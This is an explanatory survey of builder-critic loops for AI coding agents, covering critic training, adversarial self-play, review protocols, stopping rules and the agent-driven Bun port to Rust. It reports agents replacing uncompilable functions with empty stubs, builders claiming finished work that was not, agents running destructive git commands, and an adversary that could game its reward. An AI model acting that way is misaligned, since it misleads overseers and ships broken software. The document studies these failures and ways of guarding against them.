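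On SWE-bench, using the critic to choose among eight attempts scored 15.9 points higher than choosing at random, counting only tasks where the choice could affect the result. Critics trained only on benchmark runs were no better than chance at predicting which code would survive in real projects. Benchmarks are convenient for training because their tests provide labels, but a critic meant for everyday work also needs some training examples from that kind of work.

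*ExecuCritic* (2026), a separate project from ExecCritic, uses a critic's scores as part of a builder's training reward. The scores count for more when they agree with the results of running the code. This limits the damage from a badly calibrated critic, but every training task needs runnable tests. On a sample of 250 programming problems, the method reduced all seven kinds of failure counted. Errors involving imports and programming interfaces had the largest relative reduction, at 34%.

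### Training the builder and critic against each other

If the critic stays fixed while the builder trains, the builder can learn what the critic tends to miss. *RLAC* (2025) trains both models, as in a generative adversarial network. The builder writes a program, and the critic looks for one input that will make it fail. If the program fails on that input, the critic scores 1 and the builder 0; if it passes, the scores are reversed. Preference training then favours each model's outputs that scored 1 over those that scored 0.

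The critic supplies only the input, so it cannot specify a wrong answer. The expected result is the output of a reference program run on the same input. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, wrote the reference programs, and the researchers kept only those that did well on the original tests. A reference program can still be wrong on an unusual input, which is the kind the critic is meant to find. A builder that answered correctly would then lose the point.

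The adversarial method raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on nine code measures from 50.8 to 53.2, and the instruction-tuned version's from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on the results of complete test suites raised the scores to 52.3 and 55.9, but it used about 22,000 problems and ran 7.86 million test cases, compared with 2,000 problems and 192,000 test cases for the adversarial method. The adversarial method's score gains are modest, and its smaller amount of testing is the stronger result.

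In a comparison of a fixed critic and a trained one, the share of the fixed critic's inputs that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds of training, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The fixed critic's inputs had become minor variations on earlier ones. On HumanEval, the builder scored 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the fixed one, a difference of about two problems out of 164. The critics' success at exposing errors is therefore better evidence for training the critic than the builder's scores are.

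### Planting bugs for the builder to fix

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a different contest, in which one model plays both sides. As the adversary, the model plants a bug in a real project and weakens the project's tests so that they no longer catch the bug. As the builder, it sees the tests that the adversary removed and has to make them pass again. Because the adversary sets the task and does not review the builder's code, this method trains a builder more than a critic.

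The builder gets +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The adversary's reward depends on s, the share of the builder's attempts that succeed:

- If the bug fails the validity checks, the reward is −1.
- If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, it is −0.8.
- Otherwise it is 1 − 1.8s.

If the builder makes eight attempts at a bug, the adversary's reward is 0.775 when one attempt succeeds, 0.1 when four succeed and −0.8 when none do. The negative reward discourages impossible tasks. The validity checks also run the tests on the original code, where they must pass, and on the buggy code, where some must fail. This confirms that a solution exists. The harness restores the original test files before scoring, so the builder cannot pass by editing them.

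Training raised the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. It worked better than training on the same projects with issues and tests that people had written or selected. But tying the adversary's reward to the builder's success rate contributed little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for planting valid bugs, the results were almost the same. Training the builder on a fixed collection of earlier bugs worked less well, which suggests that the benefit came from a continuing supply of new ones.

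Wei and colleagues also explain how a cleverer adversary could get around the rules. It could add code that fails at random, at whatever rate earns the highest reward, and make the project so obscure that the builder can't find that code. Or it could keep setting harder versions of one narrow problem. In either case the adversary would score well while the builder learned nothing useful. They recommend basing the tasks on a wide range of real projects and stopping the contest before the adversary drifts far from its original instructions.

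## Running the rounds and deciding when to stop

Once the models are chosen, the harness needs rules for what each agent sees, which agent may edit the code, how the critic reports faults, how the agents settle disagreements and when the run ends. Block's coach and player agents follow a simple set of these rules.

### Block's coach and player

Block's *Adversarial Cooperation In Code Synthesis* (2025) describes g3, an experimental coding system that calls its builder the player and its critic the coach. Both agents receive the same requirements document, about a page long. The document lists what the software must do and leaves the implementation open, apart from basics such as the programming language and platform.

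In each turn, a fresh builder reads the requirements and the critic's latest feedback, then edits the code. A fresh critic compiles and tests the result and compares it with the requirements. The run ends when the critic explicitly approves the software or after a maximum number of turns, typically ten.

The critic disregards the builder's report of success. In one run, the builder reported that it had finished a calculator service and met every requirement. The critic found that the service accepted a rounding setting but didn't use it, let some requests skip authentication and didn't enforce encrypted connections.

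Block also asked g3 and five other coding tools to build the same application, a program for browsing git repositories in a terminal and comparing their branches side by side. People at Block then tried each result and scored its completeness:

| Tool | Model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| g3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5/5 | Met every requirement, no crashes |
| Goose | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5/5 | Met every requirement, occasional crashes |
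| Antigravity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3/5 | No side-by-side view, occasional crashes |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2/5 | Could not load branches |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.5/5 | Could not load a repository |
| Codex in VS Code | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1/5 | Crashed on starting |

g3 worked for about three hours without help and made five passes. Goose, an open-source agent that Block started, made one pass in about seven minutes. The extra half point therefore took roughly 25 times as long.

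In another run, Block withheld the critic's feedback from g3's builder. Over four rounds the builder kept finding things to improve, wrote tests and claimed that everything worked, but the final program could not load a repository. g3's builder evidently needed the feedback on this task, but other builders may not, since Goose nearly matched the full loop without a critic.

One application is very little evidence of which tool is better. Block reports a single result for each tool, its own staff did the scoring, and two of the tools ran on different models. A second run could easily reverse a difference of half a point.

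### What each agent sees

Fresh agents need a record of the work so far. Goose's *Ralph Loop*, a ready-made script that alternates a builder and a critic, keeps this record in a folder of small text files. The files hold the task, the round number, the builder's summary of its latest work and the critic's feedback. Each new agent reads the files it needs and then examines the project.

The measured advantage of a fresh context is modest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested it with Claude Opus 4.6 on the 30 pieces of work described earlier. Reviews in a fresh session had an average F1 of 0.286 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the session that produced the work, the first review averaged 0.271 and the second 0.217. Only the gap between the fresh review and the second same-session review was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper also reported a clear advantage over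 the first same-session review, but this disappeared when Song excluded a run with unverifiable records.

The evidence the critic receives can matter much more. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how well older or smaller models review patches by stronger agents. One patch was supposed to make a Django filter accept only true and false. It checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`, which looks right, but the filter still accepted 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to True.

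A patch shows what the builder changed, so a reviewer can easily miss what the builder left out. In one sample, nine patches left out required behaviour, and Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine when given only the patches. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the faulty patches in that sample. None of the six reviewers had its best balance of errors when also given the builder's full trace.

Guo and colleagues then organised the evidence for the reviewers by matching changes to requirements and listing work that might be missing, but they did not check whether it was actually missing. The list led GPT-4.1 to reject most patches, including 91% of the faulty ones and 86% of the good ones.

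When the reviewers received the results of the benchmark's official tests, five of the six improved on both kinds of error across 122 other patches, and two classified every patch correctly. The same tests had determined which patches counted as correct, so this mostly confirms that a weak reviewer can use a reliable answer, which it would not have in a real project. Guo and colleagues therefore also tried automatic code checks and generated tests, keeping a test only if it failed on the unrepaired project. On 121 patches, this system caught 76% of the faulty ones but rejected 66% of the good ones. Most of the false rejections occurred when the automatic checks were inconclusive and the reviewer had to decide.

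The critic needs the requirements, the current code and a way to run the software more than it needs the builder's account of the work. If it cannot operate the product, people have to do so. Block used g3 to start an iPhone application, but its agents could not control phone emulators well, and the project needed many further sessions with a person.

Some information is better withheld from the agents. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, the agents that wrote and reviewed the tests could see the requirements but not the reference solution, and the agents working on the solution could not see the tests. This separation keeps a mistake on one side from spreading to the other.

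### Who may edit

In most loops only the builder edits the software. A critic that also makes changes judges its own code in the next round, and the team can no longer tell whether the critic's reports are clear enough for a builder to act on.

Instructions alone are weak protection against this. Goose's script gives the critic the same developer tools as the builder so that it can run tests, and the critic's instructions do not forbid it from changing the code.

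Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, tested whether the harness could enforce the rule. They gave two coding agents a reviewer's restricted permissions and asked them to write files. Claude Code had no writing tools and changed nothing. Codex, in its read-only mode, tried to write in all five trials, and every attempt failed. The restrictions worked when an agent tried to get past them, but because the agents were asked to write, the trials do not show that a reviewer would edit code unasked.

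A critic that runs tests usually has to create files, so a strict read-only mode may be impractical. The harness can instead give the critic a disposable copy of the project and delete it after the check.

### Reporting faults

g3's critic first lists the requirements that the software meets and those it does not, then names the changes needed. *CUA-Gym* uses a more structured report. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes practice tasks for computer-using agents and another checks them. After each failed round, the checking agent writes a file with the conditions that failed, the scores it observed, any forbidden pattern it found and a recommendation. This file is the only feedback the writing agent receives, so anything left out of it is lost.

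A critic can also comment while the builder is still working. In *Opera* (2026), the critic reads the exchange between the builder and its model but cannot run commands or open files. It usually checks in every five turns. It also steps in when the builder tries to finish, repeats a command three times, runs three failing commands in a row, or takes six actions without a successful edit.

*Opera* allows the critic only one open note at a time. Until that note is closed, the critic can only update it or let the builder continue. This keeps several corrections from distracting the builder halfway through a job. After a complete build, it makes more sense for the critic to list every known fault, because holding one back would require another round.

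The report should leave out matters of taste unless the acceptance criteria cover them. Every requested edit is a chance to break something, even when the request is reasonable. In *LintEval* (2026), models tidied code in response to warnings from a linter, a program that flags poor style and likely mistakes. The table gives the change between the first and third rounds, in percentage points:

| Model | Warnings removed, in programs that passed their tests | Programs that passed their tests |
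|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.0 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | +10.0 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +1.9 | −1.2 |

All three models produced tidier code and slightly fewer working programs. The set of programs that passed changed from round to round, so the two columns don't measure this trade-off precisely.

### Adversarial Review: settling the review before editing

In g3 the builder acts on whatever the critic reports, including its mistakes. Qiu and Gill designed Adversarial Review to catch bad reports before they reach the builder. It adds a third agent to check the review. They call this agent the critic, but since the reviewer already does the critic's usual job, "auditor" is a clearer name for it. The process has six steps:

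1. The builder writes a version of the code, which then stays frozen during the review.
2. The reviewer compares the code with the original request and either approves it or lists its faults.
3. A fresh auditor reads the same material and the review. It looks for reported faults that are not real and for real faults that the reviewer missed.
4. If the auditor disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review. They continue until they agree, for at most five exchanges.
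5. The builder edits the code to fix the faults in the agreed review, and the process returns to step 2.
6. The run ends when the reviewer finds no faults on its first reading and the auditor agrees immediately.

Freezing the code stops the builder from acting on a complaint that the auditor is about to refute. However, the ending rule is so strict that the run goes back to the builder even if the two agents argue and then conclude that the code was right. The builder may then change working code for no reason.

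Qiu and Gill compared the method with simpler ones on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every agent. One of these, MARS, has three reviewers who work independently and a fourth agent that weighs their reviews.

| Method | Agents | All 105 problems | 57 hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder alone | 1 | 77% | 61% |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 61% |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 63% |
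| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 68% |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 75% |

The paper's text gives MARS 85% at one point, but 82% fits the five-point lead that it reports for Adversarial Review.

The auditor may not account for all of the rise from 77% to 87%. With one or two reviewers, the builder edited its code only once. MARS allowed two rounds, and Adversarial Review continued until a version passed cleanly. A single reviewer with the same number of rounds might have closed some of the gap, but Qiu and Gill did not test this.

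The method was also tested on SWE-bench Verified, this time as written instructions that Claude Code followed by itself. The agent first wrote a plan covering the root cause, the proposed fix and the files to change. It put the plan through the review process, then wrote the code and put that through the same process. Each phase allowed at most two passes through the outer loop.

The builder alone solved 71.6% of the 500 issues, MARS solved 72.6%, and Adversarial Review solved 75.2%. Adversarial Review solved 18 more issues than the builder alone, a gain of 3.6 points. A later section covers whether this gain could be due to chance. When working alone, the builder was also not told to write and check a plan, so planning may account for part of the difference.

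### A root cause found and a patch made too wide

One of the issues came from Matplotlib, where clearing an axis made hidden labels on a chart's inner axes reappear. The function that cleared the axis was erasing the settings that controlled those labels.

The solo agent and MARS both left that function alone and changed the code that called it. Their patches, 45 and 50 lines long, tried to restore the settings after the function had erased them, and both failed the hidden tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake but agreed at once when the auditor pointed it out. The builder then wrote a patch of about 20 lines that stopped the function from erasing the settings, and it passed.

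The extra scrutiny had the opposite effect in Astropy, a library for astronomers. The issue was a request for an option to include additional header rows when writing a table in a particular text format. The solo agent added the option in 24 lines and passed.

With Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called the format's reading function separately. The auditor did not object that this was outside the request. The builder wrote a new reading function and removed an existing setting, and the 32-line patch failed the tests. Qiu and Gill blame the wider scope but do not identify which change caused the failure.

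In the Matplotlib case, the disagreement was about the cause of the reported problem, while in the Astropy case the reviewer raised a new problem. A useful rule for the auditor would be to reject any fault that the reviewer cannot connect to the request or to behaviour that already worked. Qiu and Gill suggest stating the task's limits explicitly, but they have not tested this.

### False consensus

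Two agents that have to agree may do so without finding out who is right, which Qiu and Gill call false consensus. They found it when they ran the reviewer and auditor on 100 real pull requests. A model judge matched the agents' comments with those of human reviewers, and F1 measured the overlap. Adversarial Review scored 0.457, lower than the 0.495 of a single reviewer agent.

In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and several doubtful concerns. The auditor accepted them all and added another speculative concern. The judge classified three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

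In another case, the reviewer approved the code, but the auditor pointed out a real bug. The reviewer confidently dismissed the objection without citing any code. The auditor gave in, and the final review left out the bug.

The same tendency appears in debates between models. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that models' readiness to agree can end a debate before they reach the right answer, leaving the group less accurate than one model alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) treats conformity as only one of several reasons debate can reduce accuracy. Others are that extra text in their context easily disrupts models and that the method of combining their answers can fail.

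Prompting agents to prefer correctness over agreement may not stop them from abandoning right answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested such a prompt on debating models, and they switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often as they did without it.

Qiu and Gill instead changed what an agent has to do to win an argument. The auditor must choose one of three responses, and each determines what the reviewer does next:

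| Auditor's response | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the review | Keep every reported fault unchanged |
| Disagrees and cites code that contradicts a reported fault | Correct or drop the fault |
| Doubts a reported fault but has no contradicting code | Cite code that confirms the fault, or cite code that refutes it and drop it |

An objection can change the review only after someone cites code, so a confident tone no longer settles a dispute. The auditor can still raise a suspicion it cannot yet prove.

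With this rule and no additional agents, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. This may somewhat overstate the gain, because Qiu and Gill wrote the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark they used to score it. F1 also measures resemblance to human comments, and those comments can miss real bugs. The SWE-bench experiment used the version without the rule, so the rule's effect on finished software is unknown.

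If the loop can run code, a stronger version is to require an input that makes the software fail, as recommended earlier for critics. If the agents still disagree after a few exchanges, a person or a stronger model can decide. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* passed difficult findings on this way.

### More reviewers and repeated reviews

Adding reviewers does not reliably improve the result. In the LiveCodeBench experiment, two independent reviewers did no better than one. With two reviewers, the builder receives the false reports from both.

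Dividing the work between specialists has not helped much either. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared a team of 18 agents, each reviewing one aspect of the code, such as a particular kind of quality problem, with a single agent whose prompt combined all 18 sets of instructions. It also compared a team and a single agent that could use analysis tools. The single agents did about as well as the teams or better, both at writing reviews and at revising code. All the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and model judges did much of the scoring. Newer models should follow a long combined prompt more easily, though, which if anything favours the single agent.

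Asking for another review of the same version can do harm. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, let a reviewer running on Opus 4.6 ask questions about a piece of work, receive answers and review it again. The average number of planted errors found rose from 2.64 to 3.03 out of five, but the number of false reports rose from 5.23 to 8.47. F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. (The single review scores higher here than in Song's other experiment because Song improved the program that matches reports to errors.)

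Song gives two reasons. The easy errors were gone by the second review, so the reviewer started speculating. It also began to criticise the answers to its questions instead of the work, and telling it to ignore the answers helped only a little.

A completely fresh second review did even worse, with an F1 of 0.263. Part of that drop comes from counting repeated reports of the same error against the reviewer, and a harness could filter those repeats out. Even without them, the share of correct reports falls from about 34% to 24%.

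These were repeated reviews of unchanged work, whereas a builder-critic loop normally reviews a new version each time. The critic should check whether the edits fixed the old faults and whether they introduced new ones. Its instructions should also state that finding no faults is acceptable.

### Ending the run

A run can end without success in several ways, and each calls for a different response. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, names five end states. The right-hand column gives a sensible response to each:

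| End state | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The software meets the criteria | Deliver it |
| No-op | Nothing needed changing | Leave the software as it was |
| Blocked | The builder lacks something, such as a password or a decision | Ask a person |
| Stalled | Further rounds bring no progress | Review the specification or try another approach |
| Exhausted | The run reached its limit | Hand over the work as unapproved, with the remaining faults |

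Macedo examined 50 loops from a public library and found that 74% had named end states. This figure reflects what the loops' designers wrote down and doesn't measure how well the loops worked.

Goose's script separates most of these states. The critic writes either "SHIP" or "REVISE" to a file. The script reports a failure if the run reaches its limit, which is ten rounds by default. It also stops if it finds a file that marks the builder as blocked. But the builder's published instructions never mention that file, so a blocked builder would probably keep trying until the rounds ran out. Adding the missing instruction should prevent this.

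The harness also has to confirm that an approval came from a complete review. Xu and Chen found three ways in which their own system recorded a review as complete when it was not:

- The reviewer had received only part of the material. In a test with simulated reviewers, the system accepted a favourable verdict even when 1% of the text had arrived.
- Someone had cancelled the review just as the reviewer's process was closing.
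- The reviewer's program had ended with an error after producing a properly formatted verdict.

One team discovered a fault in its review system after collecting 25 observations for a study. The system had not saved each review's exit status, so the team could not tell which observations were affected and set all 25 aside. A harness should therefore check that the whole input arrived, the program ended normally and the verdict is readable, and it should save the results of all three checks for every review. *Opera* lets the builder continue if its critic fails, which is reasonable when the critic only gives advice. When the critic's approval ends the run, a failed review should never count as approval.

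Where possible, the stopping condition should be one that a program can measure. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a Claude Code command that takes a goal and a limit on the number of tries. For example, the goal could be a score of at least 90 from Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages, with a limit of five tries. Whenever the agent tries to stop, a separate model checks whether the goal has been met and, if not, sends the agent back to work.

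### Setting the turn limit

For small tasks, the early rounds bring most of the benefit. Arimbur found that the first repair round brought the largest gain for all seven models tested on HumanEval, between 2.4 and 9.8 percentage points, and that two rounds brought most of the total gain. *SAFEdit* (2026), a system that edits existing code, passed 51.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.6% within three attempts.

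Whole applications need more rounds. g3 made five passes on the repository browser and four on a similar desktop program. Until a team has records of its own runs to set limits from, three rounds is a reasonable starting limit for a small change, and five to ten for an application.

Reaching the limit often points to a problem with the task. *CUA-Gym* stopped at five rounds because the cases still failing by then mostly had ambiguous instructions or specifications that no script could satisfy. It rejected and logged those cases for later analysis, and found that handing them to a separate step was more cost-effective than adding rounds. Block likewise treats a run that uses up its turns as a sign that the task is too complex for the loop, in which case dividing the task is better than raising the limit.

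Running a fixed number of rounds wastes effort on easy tasks and can cut off hard ones, as *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out. The paper proposes stopping once the text no longer changes and its quality no longer improves, but the full version of this rule was counter-productive on a question-answering benchmark.

In software, a more direct measure is the list of acceptance criteria that still fail. If the same criteria fail after two rounds in a row, the builder is probably stuck, and the harness can give the problem to a fresh builder or a person. If the list is getting shorter, another round may be worth its cost even after the planned limit.

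An edit that fixes one failure can cause another, so the harness should save every version in git and rerun all the checks after each round, including those that passed before. If the run ends without approval, the harness can then return the version that met the most important criteria and list what still fails.

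## Running a loop for days on a large code base

One builder and one critic can handle a bug fix or a small application. A code base with hundreds of thousands of lines takes many agents or many sessions, so the harness also has to divide the work and keep the agents from undoing each other's changes. The port of Bun in May 2026 used about 64 agents at once for 11 days.

Bun is a program for running, building and testing JavaScript applications, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), written by Bun's creator, describes the port to Rust. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account because it bought Bun in December 2025, employs Sumner, and made the model used for much of the port, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

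### A translation with a ready-made test suite

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Forgetting to release memory makes the program slowly use more of it, and releasing it too early or twice can crash the program. Bun had many such bugs. Rust releases memory automatically when the variable that owns it goes out of scope, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause crashes.

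Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure and behaviour, and he left improvements to the style of the Rust code for later. This gave the critics an unusually exact standard, because they could compare each new file with the Zig file it replaced.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both versions. Willison (2026), in a comment also titled *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, considers this crucial to the port's success.

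### Written rules and a three-file trial

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide of about 600 lines. Gergely quotes some of its rules in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. One banned Rust's asynchronous functions, because Bun already had its own way of waiting for slow operations. Another required builders to leave a note wherever they rearranged code to satisfy the compiler, so later agents wouldn't mistake the change for an error.

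A second document recorded how long each piece of memory should last. To write it, agents examined the fields in Bun's data structures, traced how the program used them, and proposed a lifetime for each. Two critics checked each proposal. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an outside reading of the port's code history made with AI help, counts 2,253 entries in the document. Builders could look up these decisions, which kept different agents from handling the same memory in incompatible ways. Critics also compared the two documents for contradictions, and Sumner read both.

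The trial run covered only three of the 1,448 Zig files. Each file went through the following steps, which the later stages repeated:

1. A builder wrote the Rust version.
2. Two critics, each in a fresh context, looked for ways in which it was wrong.
3. A fourth agent, the fixer, applied their corrections.

The critics were given the changes but not the builder's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. They also checked each translated file against the Zig original and the two documents.

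A critic told to assume code is wrong may invent faults. According to michaellady, several later stages guarded against this by sending disagreements to a third agent. Verifiers had to dismiss a reported difference unless they could cite the relevant lines in both languages and a visible effect on behaviour. This requirement resembles the evidence rule in Adversarial Review. Sumner does not report how many false objections the critics made.

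### A memory bug that the compiler accepted

One bug the critics caught was in the code that closes a pipe, a channel through which Bun exchanges data with another program. Bun uses a C library called libuv for this. The builder's version compiled and looked reasonable, but it would have failed as follows:

1. Bun asks libuv to close the pipe. The request returns immediately, while libuv keeps the pipe's memory address to finish the job later.
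2. The Rust variable that owns the pipe goes out of use, so Rust releases the memory.
3. libuv returns to the address to finish closing the pipe, but the memory may now contain something else.
4. libuv then calls a Bun function that releases the same memory a second time.

Rust's compiler could not catch this because it does not track addresses held by a C library. The critic had to know that libuv finishes closing a pipe after the request returns. Its correction changed one line:

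```rust
pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)             // before
Box::leak(pipe).close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)  // after
```

`Box::leak` stops Rust from releasing the memory automatically. Bun's own function then releases it once, after libuv has finished.

The bug came from Rust's automatic release of memory, the feature that had made the language attractive. Zig has no such feature, so a line that is safe in Zig can become unsafe when an agent translates it literally into Rust. Tests can easily miss this fault because the program often keeps working until something else reuses the released memory.

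### Compiler errors and failing tests as queues

After the trial, the harness ran the same steps on the remaining files, producing about 1,300 lines of code per minute at its peak. Each change went through two critics and a fixer, but none of the code worked yet when the translation was finished.

The remaining stages turned each kind of failure into a list of jobs. The times in the table are Gergely's estimates:

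| Stage | Jobs in the queue | Starting size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Zig files | 1,448 files | About 2 days |
| Compilation | Compiler errors, grouped by file | About 16,000 errors | About 12 hours |
| First runs | Crashes, grouped by Bun command | Not given | Not given |
| Local tests | Failing tests, from batches of about 100 test files | Not given | About 2 days |
| Tests on every platform | Failing test files | 972 files | About 3 days |

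For the compilation stage, Sumner split the program into about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles separately. Some crates had circular dependencies, so agents first worked out where the shared code belonged and moved it. The harness then ran the compiler on each crate, saved the errors to a file and divided them among the agents. No agent ran the compiler again until that batch was finished, because 64 agents compiling at once would have slowed everything down.

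The 64 agents worked in 16 groups of four, each with a builder, two critics and a fixer.

A queue like this gives each builder a small job and a definite sign of success, and shows whether the whole run is making progress. In the final stage, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and every test passed on Linux a day and a half later. The Windows and Mac versions also had to pass before Sumner merged the port on 14 May.

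By then the agents had made 6,778 commits (saved sets of changes), and the port added 1,009,272 lines. On Linux, the test suite made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any, but some did change. One checked that Bun rejected deeply nested data. The Rust version used less memory for each level and could read that data, so the test needed deeper nesting.

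### Agents that overwrote each other's work

About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began interfering with each other because they shared one copy of the project and were running Git commands that make sense for someone working alone. One ran `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted changes. Another restored stashed changes, and a third ran `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes.

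Sumner had the agents share four copies of the project, 16 to a copy, because giving each agent its own would have filled the disk. To make this possible, Sumner banned every git command except those that committed a specific file, and also banned slow commands.

Even with separate copies, someone has to combine the changes. michaellady found that some workflows resolved conflicting edits by automatically keeping the version from the agent combining them. This can discard another agent's work without a clear record, though there is no direct evidence that it did so here. Dividing the work by file avoids most conflicts. It is safer to let one agent make all the edits to files that many parts of the program use.

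Instructions alone did not stop some tests from starting around 10,000 processes or using up all the machine's network connections, so Sumner used the operating system to limit each test's memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times, so a run of this length has to be able to resume from saved work.

### Functions with nothing in them

When Sumner asked the agents to get every crate to compile, some replaced functions that didn't compile with stubs, which are placeholders that do no real work. The compiler accepts a stub, so the error count fell while the program lost features. Some agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds.

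Sumner then told the critics to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Within a few hours, the agents stopped writing the stubs and long comments. The change worked because it corrected the instructions for every agent at once. Repairing the stubs by hand would not have stopped the agents from writing more of them.

The rule targets the comment, however, so a stub without one could still get through. A more complete set of rules would have three parts:

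- The task asks for the original behaviour and does not treat successful compilation as the goal.
- Builders label unfinished code with a fixed marker, and the harness refuses to finish while any marker remains.
- Critics reject any function that returns a constant or does nothing, unless the original did the same.

The port had something like the second part. michaellady found that builders used a standard marker for blocked work and that no markers remained when Sumner merged the code. But a temporary number had no marker, only a comment that the real value would come in a later stage, and nobody replaced it. It set the size of a block of memory for storing file names, so the limit on stored names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it and crashed.

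### Faults found after the merge

That crash was one of 19 known regressions, or faults that the port introduced. The team had fixed all of them by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One fault involved assertions, which check that something is true while a program runs. The Zig code had an assertion that added a file to a list and checked the result, and Zig always ran that code. In the Rust version, the compiler removed the assertion from release builds, so users' copies of Bun never added the file and automatic page reloading failed in some React projects. Debug builds, which developers use for testing, still worked. A critic that compared the text of the two files could easily have approved the translation, and a test could have caught the fault only by exercising this case in a release build.

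The compiler's protection also had gaps. Rust code can turn off some memory checks inside blocks marked `unsafe`, which a program needs to work with C libraries. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated review from a week after the merge, counted 13,365 such blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become ordinary checked code. It also found functions labelled safe that could still misuse memory, though they had passed the critics and the tests.

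Later fixes needed checking too. michaellady describes a set of repairs for 36 security problems. The team dropped three repairs that had been applied automatically. One released memory too early, another kept a reference to data that might no longer exist, and the third didn't close the security hole.

The new version also fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig release. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. That release contained many other changes, so the port does not account for the whole delay.

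### What the port cost

Before the merge, the agents used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion tokens of input cached from earlier calls, and 690 million tokens of output. At list prices, this cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, and says the team would never have spent that time on it.

In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026), a developer points out that the $165,000 excludes the test servers and the work by staff and agents after the merge. On 27 July, Bun's automated account had 2,475 proposed changes waiting, up from 1,277 on 9 July, though not all of them concerned the port. Lockwood suggests that the total could be approaching $800,000, but this assumes continued spending of $10,000 a day, and no figure for that spending has been published.

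### How much the critics contributed

The port shows that a builder-critic loop can be part of a successful project of this size, but nobody ran the port without the critics, so we can't tell how much they helped. The compiler, the test suite and the porting rules also protected against errors, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting their instructions. Sumner published three bugs that the critics caught, but not the total number they caught, the number of false reports or the critics' share of the cost.

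A team planning a similar port could measure this cheaply during the trial by translating a few dozen files twice, once with critics and once without, then counting the failing tests and the faults that people find later. If the critics mostly catch what the compiler and tests would catch anyway, the team may need only one critic, or none. The pipe bug suggests that critics are most useful where Rust meets C code, so the team could reserve the second critic for those files.

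There is also some reason to doubt the tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be trusted to check a million new lines. Kelley created Zig and had a strained relationship with Bun, but the objection is fair. Passing the suite could only establish that the new version matched the old one where a test existed, and the tests did not cover the 19 regressions. Kelley also calls the new code unreviewed, which is too strong. AI critics reviewed it and Sumner read a lot of it, although michaellady found no approving review by another person.

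Gergely concludes that repeating the project would take an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens. New software usually starts without such a suite.

### TheBotCompany: building new software over several days

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TheBotCompany*, tested a loop on new software. A person provides a description of 20 to 80 words, and three permanent manager agents repeat these phases:

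1. **Strategy.** The first manager chooses the next milestone and sets a limit on the number of work cycles.
2. **Execution.** The second manager creates worker agents, such as a programmer or a tester, and assigns them jobs until it considers the milestone complete.
3. **Verification.** The third manager checks the result, with workers of its own if necessary, and passes or fails it.

The verification manager requires evidence, such as test results, instead of relying on the execution team's claims. It can also hide earlier discussion from its workers so that they assess the work independently. Workers run one at a time, which is slower than Bun's 64 agents but avoids most of the conflicts that Sumner had to solve.

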